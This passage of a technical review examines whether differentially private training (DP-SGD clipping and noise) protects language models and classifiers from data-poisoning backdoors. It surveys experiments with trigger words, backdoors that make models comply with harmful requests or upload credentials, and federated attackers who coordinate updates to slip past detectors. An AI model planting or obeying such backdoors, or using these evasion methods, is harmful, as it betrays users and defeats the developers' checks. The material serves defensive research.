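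These methods reduce the resources needed to process each example, but private training still needs very large batches. VaultGemma's training used 2,048 of Google's TPU chips. Each core handled four examples at a time, and the system added up gradients from 64 rounds before every update.

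## Tests on large language models

Studies of private fine-tuning have mostly measured accuracy on clean data. In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) tested DP-SGD against a backdoor in a language model with three billion parameters. Amulet is a software library for checking whether a defence against one risk makes a model more or less exposed to others.

The experiment used Llama-3.2-3B, a language model from Meta, with a linear layer added on top to classify sentiment. The model was trained with LoRA on SST-2, a set of 67,349 short film-review texts. Poisoned texts had the string "cf" inserted at a random point and were given the target label. The table shows accuracy on 872 ordinary test texts, followed by attack success, both averaged over five runs.

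| Poisoned texts | No defence | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (0.01%) | 95.9%, 17.4% | 94.4%, 2.4% | 90.3%, 1.3% |
| 67 (0.1%) | 95.9%, 98.9% | 94.2%, 3.6% | 90.1%, 2.0% |
| 673 (1%) | 96.2%, 99.95% | 94.1%, 54.7% | 89.5%, 50.2% |
| 3,367 (5%) | 95.9%, 100% | 93.8%, 97.3% | 88.1%, 98.6% |

With 67 poisoned texts, DP-SGD at ε = 1 almost eliminated a backdoor that otherwise worked nearly every time. Accuracy was 5.7 points below the 95.8% of an undefended model trained on clean data. At ε = 8, the protection was almost as good and the accuracy loss was only 1.5 points. With 673 poisoned texts, about half the attacks succeeded at either ε. With 3,367, the defence gave almost no protection, and the accuracy loss at ε = 1 was largest, at 7.6 points.

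In this experiment, a text model resisted a backdoor at a privacy budget strict enough to provide useful privacy, whereas Xu and colleagues' defence succeeded only at settings that did not. Short texts alone do not explain why their defence failed on TREC, because SST-2's texts are short too. However, SST-2 has about twelve times as many training texts as TREC, and the 67 poisoned texts are a much smaller share of it than Xu and colleagues' 25 were of TREC. Either difference could explain the better result.

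The attack success rates at ε = 1 probably make the defence look slightly better than it was. With 67 poisoned texts, the private model misclassified 9.9% of ordinary test texts but only 2.0% of the base-class texts that contained the trigger. SST-2's two classes are about equal in size, so if the trigger had no effect, the model must have misclassified about 18% of the target-class texts. A model this biased towards the base class will resist any attack that tries to make it predict the target class. The bias is far too small to explain the fall in attack success from 98.9%, but it could explain why the defence did slightly better at ε = 1 than at ε = 8.

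Waheed and colleagues did not test clipping without noise, and they do not state the clipping norm or the noise multiplier. A budget of ε = 1 requires considerably more noise than ε = 8, but with 673 poisoned texts, attack success at the two budgets differed by only 4.5 points, about the standard error of each figure. If noise gave most of the protection, the stricter budget should have protected the model clearly better. Clipping or slower learning therefore seems the more likely cause, but confirming this would take a run with clipping but no noise and an ordinary run stopped at the same accuracy.

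### How far the small accuracy loss generalises

A pretrained model of this size has little left to learn about judging film reviews, but private training can reduce accuracy much more when fine-tuning has to teach a new skill. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025), the attacker publishes a model with a backdoor for extracting the data that other developers later use to fine-tune it. DP-SGD largely blocked the extraction from Llama-3.1-8B, but accuracy on mathematics fell by between 67.1% and 91.4%. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026), DP-SGD at ε = 4 completely stopped the theft of secrets, but the model lost more than half of its gain from fine-tuning on tasks that required a new capability. Neither attack poisons the fine-tuning data, so these results are relevant only to the loss of accuracy.

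Waheed and colleagues also found that ONION defended better than DP-SGD against a trigger like "cf". ONION uses a language model to find and delete words that make a text less natural. When they applied it to both the training texts and the test inputs, attack success stayed between 6.8% and 8.3% whether there were 6 poisoned texts or 3,367, and accuracy fell by about two points. But ONION depends on the trigger being conspicuous. In question-answering tests in *GradSentry*, where the trigger was a Biblical writing style instead of an odd word, attacks succeeded 93% to 99% of the time against ONION. DP-SGD does not rely on any assumption about what the trigger looks like, but no one has yet tested it on a large language model with a writing-style trigger.

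### What the group-privacy bound explains

Waheed and colleagues attribute the pattern in their results to a theorem by Ma, Zhu and Hsu, in which differential privacy protects less as the number of poisoned records grows. They write that the bound guarantees protection when few records are poisoned. With ε = 1 and 67 poisoned texts, however, it guarantees only that the attacker's average cost stays above e⁻⁶⁷, or about 10⁻²⁹, of its value without poison. An attack that succeeded virtually every time would satisfy that guarantee, so the theorem cannot explain the observed 2.0%.

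The privacy guarantee stops limiting attack success well before 67 poisoned records. If a private model trained on clean data assigns 1% of texts containing the trigger to the target class, the guarantee sets no limit once there are five poisoned records at ε = 1, or one at ε = 8. Yet the defended model withstood 67 at both budgets. A tighter calculation, which treats all of training as one addition of Gaussian noise, still allows about 18 records to raise attack success from 1% to over 99% at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

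The theorem and the experiment match only in that more poison means less protection, which is true of any limit on the influence of single examples. Waheed and colleagues' second explanation fits better. They say that 67 poisoned texts are a few outliers that clipping and noise can suppress, while 3,367 form a group whose gradients share a direction, and a limit on each record does not restrain the group. This explanation does not depend on a privacy guarantee, and it is consistent with Hong and colleagues' finding that an attacker can overcome clipping by using more poisoned records.

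DP-SGD raised the number of poisoned texts the attacker needed to succeed about half the time. Attack success passed 50% somewhere between 6 and 67 texts without a defence, but reached about 50% at 673 texts with DP-SGD. The defence therefore multiplied the number needed by between 10 and about 110.

### A nearly constant number of poisoned examples

How much this defense helps depends on how many poisoned examples an attack needs. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attack's success depends on the absolute number of poisoned examples rather than their percentage of the training data. Researchers used to describe the requirement as a percentage, which would make large datasets hard to poison.

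In one study, researchers pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text. They tested a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary document, the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The attack failed with 100 such documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this had little effect on the attack.

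Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples, with a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests when they contained the trigger. They summarised the results with a fitted formula for k poisoned examples in a dataset of n:

attack success ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^k).

By this formula, an attacker needs about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 to succeed half the time, and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same data, but dataset size also had little effect in the measurements themselves. When they trained GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German, attack success passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for all three dataset sizes.

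The number of poisoned examples needed depends on what the backdoor has to do. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) trained an AI agent 161 times with a backdoor meant to make it upload the user's credentials. The backdoor never formed reliably with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half the data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models were more vulnerable. With the same corpus and share of poison, attack success after clean post-training rose from 13% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 93% for one with 4 billion.

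### What a constant number means for clipping and noise

Given these findings, the percentage of poisoned texts is a poor guide to whether DP-SGD will stop an attack. DP-SGD withstood the poisoning of 0.1% of SST-2, or 67 texts. The same percentage would be 560 texts in DBPedia and 10,000 in a dataset of 10 million. A defender who relies on the SST-2 result to protect a much larger dataset could face an attack many times stronger than any in the experiment.

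A constant number of poisoned examples helps the defender in one way. An attacker who plants only as many as an undefended model requires will plant a few dozen or a few hundred, and DP-SGD worked well against 67. But someone who can post 67 reviews on a website can often post 673, and a larger dataset usually gives strangers more places to contribute, so the defence makes an attack harder but still feasible.

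Nobody has measured whether the number of poisoned records needed *against DP-SGD* also stays constant as the dataset grows. There is some reason to expect it to rise. In one pass through the data under plain gradient descent, k poisoned records can move the model by at most kηc/B, where η is the learning rate, c is the clipping threshold and B is the batch size. More data allows larger batches at the same privacy budget, and doubling B halves this limit unless the developer also doubles the learning rate, which is a common adjustment for larger batches.

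One of Souly and colleagues' smaller experiments may help explain how the defence raises the number of poisoned examples an attack needs. When they cut the learning rate for GPT-3.5-turbo to a sixteenth, using a dataset of 1,000, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. If clipping protects a model mainly by slowing its learning, it should also increase the number needed by some factor instead of blocking the attack altogether. Waheed and colleagues' results fit this pattern, although the researchers did not measure how fast their models learned.

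In the second experiment, Souly and colleagues tested how the spread of poison over batches affects an attack. They continued the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the share of poison within each poisoned batch from 10% to 50%. With denser batches, the model needed more poisoned examples in total to learn the behaviour. The researchers suspect that it has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data, so poison concentrated in fewer steps is less effective. Private training uses large batches and therefore fewer steps per pass, which might weaken a backdoor even without clipping or noise. However, batches as dense as those in the experiment would be rare in practice, so the effect may be small. To rule it out, an experimenter would need to train the undefended model with the same batch size as the private one.

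### Finding poisoned examples one at a time

Xu and colleagues' case for clipping assumes that a poisoned example stands out by itself, through an unusually large gradient. *GradSentry* puts a related idea to a direct test by scoring each training example separately and discarding those with high scores before fine-tuning starts. The method has four steps:

1. It computes each example's gradient for the model's output layer, and keeps an eighth of the rows and an eighth of the columns to save time.
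2. It finds the 16 largest singular values of this matrix, which measure how much of the gradient lies along each of its main directions.
3. It divides these values by their sum to get shares p₁ to p₁₆ and computes the normalised entropy, −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ / ln 16. The result is 0 if one direction accounts for the whole gradient and 1 if all 16 contribute equally.
4. It looks for a gap between a low-scoring and a high-scoring group of examples and discards everything above the gap. If there is no clear gap, it uses a cutoff of 0.7.

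The tests used Llama-2-7B, four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger: odd words, a fixed sentence, words placed in several parts of the prompt, and the Biblical style. With 10% of the examples poisoned, attacks succeeded between 50% and 99.5% of the time on the undefended model and never after filtering. The filter found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, and it still did so when the poisoned share ranged from 1% to 90%. Methods that group similar examples did much worse when most of the examples were poisoned.

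To catch every poisoned example, the filter had to discard some clean ones, and the share varied by dataset. When the data contained no poison, it removed fewer than 1% of the examples from three of the datasets but 10.6% from WebQA, a set of questions from web searches. With 10% poison, the filter's F1 score on WebQA was between 70% and 73%. Since recall was complete, clean examples made up more than 40% of what it removed. That is tolerable at 10% poison, but Waheed and colleagues' backdoor needed only 0.1%. At that share, a filter that discarded a tenth of the clean data would remove about a hundred clean examples for every poisoned one.

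The researchers also tested the filter against an attacker who knew how it worked. This attacker tried to make the gradient look more normal by adding ordinary sentences to each poisoned question and keeping the first 50% or 70% of the correct answer before the malicious part. The filter still found every poisoned example, and the attack success rate after filtering was zero. The researchers describe, but did not test, a stronger attack that optimises the poisoned text directly to lower its entropy score, and they limit their claim of robustness accordingly.

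### Why this does not vindicate clipping

*GradSentry* shows that individual poisoned examples can stand out, but it does not show whether their gradients are unusually long, which clipping requires. Dividing the singular values by their sum removes the effect of the gradient's length, the only thing clipping changes. A poisoned gradient could therefore be shorter than the clipping norm and still get a high score, so a defender could not infer from a successful filter that clipping would have worked on the same data.

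The score might also partly reflect the length of the answers. The output layer's gradient is a sum with one term for each token the model has to predict, and each term lies along a single direction. Every poisoned answer in the tests included the same phrase inviting the reader to click on a malicious link. The phrase adds several tokens to answers that are usually short, and so adds directions to the gradient. Keeping part of the correct answer, as the adaptive attacker did, would not reduce the number of directions.

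If this explanation is right, the method would not work on ordinary text classifiers. A classifier predicts one label per text, so the gradient of its output layer has only one term and one direction, and the entropy would be zero for both clean and poisoned texts. This is an inference from the formula, because the experiments covered only question answering. The measure that works best for poisoned answers would therefore not help detect the backdoors that Xu and colleagues and Waheed and colleagues studied.

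A filter could still complement DP-SGD, though no study has tested the combination. In Waheed and colleagues' experiment, DP-SGD failed against 673 poisoned texts but worked against 67, so a filter that removed nine tenths of the poison could weaken a strong attack enough for DP-SGD to stop it. Because the filter would not need to catch every poisoned text, it could discard fewer clean ones.

### Clean examples that strengthen the poison

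Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that the same poisoned examples can be harmless by themselves but produce a backdoor once a developer adds clean data. This is evidence against the idea that a poisoned example has a fixed influence, which clipping can reduce.

In their main experiment, the researchers instructed the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for a user named Michael. The resulting 5,000 poisoned examples contained no German words, and a second copy of the model fine-tuned on them never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar number lists, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After fine-tuning on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and never when it didn't.

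Longer training does not explain the change. When Clarke and colleagues trained the model on the poisoned examples alone for as many steps as the largest mixture, it never answered in German. Using 20 times as many poisoned examples without clean data raised the rate of German answers to at most 4%. In a dataset fixed at 30,000 examples, the backdoor was strongest when 30% of the examples were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were poisoned.

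The effect also appeared without this unusual way of passing on a trait through unrelated data. In one test, the poisoned examples paired the name Michael with bird names that had fallen out of use since the 19th century. Trained on 600 of these alone, Qwen3-8B answered in the style of a 19th-century person 8.1% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael. Adding 20,000 examples with other users and current bird names raised this to 71.9%. In another test, the researchers put a white patch on 500 pictures of the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and labelled them 7. A small network trained on these pictures classified 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled 0s to 4s without the patch raised this to 60.5%.

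Clarke and colleagues explain the effect as a problem of attribution. In the poisoned data, the trigger always appears together with the task, such as continuing a number sequence, so the model can link the new behaviour to either one. Clean examples of the same task without the behaviour rule out the task, which leaves the trigger. They express this in a regression model, where the share of the behaviour that the trained model shows in response to the trigger is

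L = 1 / (1 + b/nₚ + b/(a + q·n_c)).

Here nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and b describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of a = 50 and b = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises L to 0.76, but unrelated data (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03.

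The experimental results mostly match the model's predictions. The German answers disappeared when general instructions replaced the clean number lists. The model also predicts that a large amount of clean data cannot make up for too few poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones.

This result is compatible with the finding by Souly and colleagues that clean data made little difference, because their fine-tuning datasets already contained the necessary contrast. For every harmful request with the trigger and a compliant answer, they included one without the trigger and with a refusal. The clean data they varied consisted of harmless instructions, which resemble the poisoned task less. In the regression model, adding such data to a dataset with enough contrast would change little. Neither study tested this explanation.

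### What the effect implies for clipping

Clarke and colleagues did not test clipping, so its role here must be inferred. In a film-review classifier, clean reviews contribute almost nothing to the gradient for the trigger phrase. They can still help the backdoor indirectly, by preventing the model from fitting the poisoned labels through features that all reviews share. The model then keeps making errors on the poisoned reviews, and their gradients stay large until it learns the trigger. Clipping can shorten those gradients, but the clean data still keeps them pointing towards the trigger.

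The effect undermines any estimate of a defence's strength that assumes each poisoned example adds a fixed amount. Two datasets with the same 67 poisoned texts could need different clipping norms if one has more clean texts of the same kind. Differential privacy's guarantee is unaffected, because it holds for any combination of other records.

The effect of added clean data may have limited practical importance for ordinary text backdoors. Clarke and colleagues' network almost always misclassified patched digits from 0 to 4, the same kind as the poisoned ones, with or without that data. The clean data mattered for carrying the backdoor over to other digits. Most text experiments, including those of Xu and colleagues and Waheed and colleagues, test the trigger on the same kind of text that the attacker poisoned, and their training sets already contain thousands of clean examples for contrast.

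The choice of optimiser could matter more. When Clarke and colleagues replaced AdamW, a variant of Adam, with plain gradient descent in the German experiment on a smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, the backdoor never formed. In the bird experiment on Qwen3-8B, plain gradient descent still produced the 19th-century style but did not tie it to the name Michael. Private training can use either kind of optimiser, so a developer who switched from Adam to plain DP-SGD might wrongly credit clipping for weakening a backdoor when the change of optimiser was responsible.

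The results also affect how a defender could choose a clipping norm by planting a known trigger in a copy of the training data. The trial needs the full dataset, because a small sample may contain too little contrasting data for the backdoor to form. The defender would then pick a norm that looked safe on the sample but failed to stop the same poison in the full dataset. The trial also needs to vary the number of planted examples, since a norm that stops 67 examples may not stop 673.

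## Attackers who adapt to clipping and noise

Xu et al. and Waheed et al. tested their defences against attackers who had not adapted to them. An attacker who knows that the developer clips gradients and adds noise could design an attack to evade both. Much of the research on such attackers concerns federated learning.

### Clipping a participant's whole update

In each round of federated learning, a central server sends the current model to a selection of participants, such as phones or hospitals. Each participant trains the model on its own data and returns an update, the difference between the new parameters and the old ones. The server averages the updates and uses the average to change the shared model.

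*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2020) compares two ways of making federated learning private. In the local version, each participant trains with DP-SGD on its own records. In the central version, the server clips each participant's whole update, just as DP-SGD clips a single example's gradient, and then adds noise to the combined result. Central clipping limits what one participant can do in a round, however many poisoned records that participant holds. Hong and colleagues' attacker overcame per-example clipping by adding records. An attacker gains less from doing so under central clipping and has to control more participants instead.

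However, a malicious participant in federated learning can send the server any update, while someone who poisons a centrally trained classifier can choose only the texts and labels that the developer's code turns into gradients. The participant can therefore send an update of the maximum permitted length in every round. If participants do their own clipping and add their own noise, a malicious one can also skip both steps. Naseri and colleagues found that a backdoor can even become stronger when only the honest participants add noise.

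### Norm clipping with weak noise

In an early test, *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) found that a backdoor survived clipping when the attacker controlled at least 5% of the participants in a round. The settings that stopped the backdoor also greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy.

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019). They trained a network on digits handwritten by 3,383 people, with 30 participants in each round. The attacker wanted the model to read 7s by certain writers as 1s. In the tests of the defence, one malicious participant took part in every round and knew the clipping threshold. A threshold of 3 largely stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy. A threshold of 5 did not stop it, but adding a little Gaussian noise weakened it further. They called this combination of clipping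 and noise "weak" differential privacy because the noise is too small for a useful privacy guarantee.

The threshold of 3 had little effect on accuracy because about 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2 in most rounds. It still let the attacker send an update more than 50% longer than those. Sun and colleagues acknowledged that their attack might not be the most harmful one possible within the threshold, and that an attacker who planned over several rounds might do better. Honest participants could also hold correctly labelled 7s by the same writers, which helped to correct the model. If the attacker instead used a trigger phrase that no honest participant uses, honest data would not correct the model in this way.

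In a similar experiment with 2,400 participants, Naseri and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 88% without a defence, 37% with clipping alone, and 16% with clipping plus weak noise. With ε = 3, the local version reduced the rate to 10% and the central version to 6%, with limited loss of accuracy. They also tested on tweets and Reddit comments, and concluded that both versions weaken backdoors overall, though the balance between protection and accuracy varies.

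### Tests on text

An attack designed for text withstood the same defence much better. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) tests a backdoor that changes only the vectors representing rare words, using the strictest clipping and strongest noise that left ordinary performance intact. These settings disturbed the backdoor during training but hardly reduced its final success. Doubling the noise noticeably harmed ordinary performance, yet the backdoor still worked about 75% of the time. Tighter clipping did weaken the backdoor, but it also harmed ordinary performance. Limiting the length of the whole update does little against a change confined to a few parameters, because such a change can be short and still have a large effect on texts that contain the trigger.

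In *Evaluating differential privacy on language processing federated learning*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Van Opstal (2024) tested weak noise on data spread unevenly among participants. The model sorted news articles into four topics. Ten of the 100 participants took part in each round, and a malicious one joined every tenth round with a one-word trigger. Higher values of a parameter β meant the topics were spread more evenly. The table shows average accuracy followed by average backdoor success. The figures for the defended models also average over three clipping thresholds.

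| β | No defence | Noise σ = 0.01 | Noise σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39.0%, 6.8% | 39.2%, 7.0% | 35.6%, 8.7% |
| 1 | 44.1%, 3.9% | 44.2%, 4.1% | 38.0%, 5.7% |
| 2 | 47.8%, 7.8% | 47.7%, 8.1% | 39.5%, 10.4% |

Only one of the 18 combinations of threshold, noise and β had a lower average backdoor success than the undefended model, and the difference was 0.01 points. These averages do not support Van Opstal's conclusion that the weaker noise reduced the backdoor. The stronger noise did not weaken the backdoor either, and it lowered accuracy by about three to eight points.

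However, the experiment was a poor test of the defence. The backdoor faded soon after each attack, so the averages mostly cover rounds when it was nearly absent even without a defence. The classifier was also weak, given that guessing among four topics would give 25% accuracy.

### Noise as cover for malicious updates

Many federated defences try to detect and discard malicious updates, often by comparing the updates' lengths and directions. In June 2026, *Your Privacy My Cloak* reported that these detectors can fail under the local version of private training, in which every participant adds noise. Without noise, malicious updates resemble one another and differ from honest ones, but the noise makes all the updates point in nearly unrelated directions, which largely hides that difference.

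Each round of the experiments used 30 of the 120 participants, and six of those 30 were malicious. Half of each malicious participant's data contained the backdoor. The researchers compared attackers who followed the private training procedure, attackers who skipped it, and attackers who coordinated their updates so that each one looked like an ordinary noisy update. Averaged across three image datasets, one text dataset and six detectors, the coordinated attack succeeded 90.3% of the time, compared with 57.5% for attackers who followed the procedure and 51.9% for those who skipped it.

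The text task was to classify tweets from the Sentiment-140 dataset as positive or negative. The table gives attack success on this task at ε = 5.

| Detector | Followed private training | Skipped it | Coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| DeepSight | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Krum | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Flame | 41.7% | 47.7% | 97.6% |
| MESAS | 98.5% | 98.8% | 99.1% |
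| FreqFed | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| FLShield | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.5% |

On text, coordination helped attackers only against Flame, because the simpler attacks already defeated the other five detectors. Flame kept 1% of the malicious updates from attackers who acted separately, but 96% of those from coordinated attackers, while keeping only 42% of the honest ones. Coordination worked less well in two other setups. Attack success under Flame was 24.9% with two coordinated attackers instead of six, and Flame detected the malicious updates when the researchers divided the data among participants differently.

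The first row, with no detector in place, is more relevant to DP-SGD itself. Attackers who followed the private procedure succeeded almost every time. Even at ε = 1, they succeeded 98.9% of the time on tweets and 77.3% on handwritten digits. A fifth of the participants poisoned half of their data, so about a tenth of all the data was poisoned. In Waheed and colleagues' experiment, DP-SGD had already failed at half that share.

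The tweet classifiers in the table were only 55% to 65% accurate on a task where guessing gives about 50%, so they had learned the trigger far better than the task. Their low accuracy also makes the Flame results harder to interpret, because the study reports attack success without subtracting ordinary errors. The models that Flame defended misclassified 43% to 45% of ordinary tweets, so attack success of 41.7% or 47.7% is about what a model with no backdoor would show. Flame may therefore have stopped the simpler attacks completely.

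The researchers then tested countermeasures on handwritten digits instead of text. Randomly discarding some updates lowered the model's accuracy more noticeably than the attack's success. Adding strong noise at the server cut attack success from 99.9% to 42.5%, but accuracy fell from 88.2% to 11.2%, about the same as guessing among ten digits. They also considered rejecting late updates, because coordination takes time, but that would work only if all participants had similar devices and connections.

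A developer who trains a classifier centrally is better placed to resist these attacks. The coordinated attack relies on participants adding their own noise, and the researchers note that attackers would have no noise to imitate if only the server added it. The developer also computes every gradient and can inspect it before adding noise. An attacker who supplies only texts cannot skip the clipping or the noise.

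### How much noise language models tolerate

Two further studies from 2026 show that some language models tolerate very little noise, although neither tests the ordinary threat to a text classifier. In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), hospitals or other organisations jointly fine-tune a question-answering model. The attacker is the server, which plants a backdoor that inserts advertisements into the model's answers. The participants clip their updates and add noise to hide their data from the server, but this cannot limit what the server does to the finished model.

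The largest noise multiplier that kept training stable was σ = 10⁻⁴, which the researchers do not regard as a practical privacy defence. In training without poisoning, even this much noise lowered the average quality score for answers to medical questions from 7.69 to 3.69 out of 10. The attack still succeeded 100% of the time with full fine-tuning and 95% of the time with LoRA.

Such a small multiplier did so much harm because the model is large. Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion parameters, so with full fine-tuning and σ = 10⁻⁴, the noise vector is about nine times as long as the longest update the clipping allows. Averaging over four participants only halves the noise. Waheed and colleagues lost just 1.5 points of accuracy at ε = 8 with a 3-billion-parameter model, but they used LoRA and central training on a simpler task. The federated result therefore shows that adding noise to whole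 updates from a few participants can do serious harm, but not that every large model needs such weak noise.

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) studied an attack meant to extract data rather than cause misclassification. The attacker poisons training so that GPT-2 memorises a secret from someone else's records, such as a Social Security number. DP-SGD stopped the model from producing the secret at every noise level tested, but a more sensitive attack could still pick it out from a list of candidates by querying the model's loss.

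| Noise multiplier σ | ε | Validation loss | Secret's rank among candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | No guarantee | 0.71 | 1st |
| 0.001 | No guarantee | 1.90 | 1st |
| 0.01 | No guarantee | 3.20 | Top 5 |
| 0.16 | 500 | 3.76 | Top 50 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 4.01 | Top 100 |
| 0.41 | 10 | 4.81 | Top 100 |

At ε = 100 and ε = 10, the secret scored below the average of the other candidates, so a place in the top 100 is weak evidence of a leak. But the noise at these settings had ruined the model. A loss of 0.71 means the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of 49%, and a loss of 4.81 means less than 1%. The loss was almost as high without poisoning, so the noise alone caused this damage.

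Al Mamun and colleagues present the attack as a way around differential privacy, but the secret ranked first only at noise levels that gave no privacy guarantee. In these tests, the attacker could also change the training procedure, not only the data.

### What an adaptive test would need

In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to overcome it. For a centrally trained text classifier, the attacker should know the clipping norm, noise multiplier, optimiser and length of training, but not the random noise drawn in the final run. The attacker should control only a fixed number of texts and their labels. Letting the attacker submit arbitrary updates, as in federated learning, would overstate the threat.

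To test the defence against an adaptive attacker, the experimenter would let the attacker practise on copies of the classifier trained with the defence, then choose the trigger and poisoned texts that work best. The experimenter would then test the attack on several new training runs, because a single run could succeed or fail by chance. An unpoisoned model trained in the same way would show whether the trigger misleads the classifier even without poisoning. The most useful result would be the number of poisoned texts needed to reach a given attack success rate with and without the defence. The defender would have to choose the clipping and noise settings beforehand, using only clean accuracy. The comparison should also include ordinary training with a lower learning rate or fewer epochs.

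Two studies cover parts of a test against attackers who adapt to clipping and noise. Xu and colleagues optimised trigger words against a model but did not search for poisoned texts that survive clipping. Waheed and colleagues varied the number of poisoned texts but kept a simple, fixed trigger. Neither group let the attacker optimise against the defended training process, and it is unclear whether anyone else has done so for a centrally trained text classifier.
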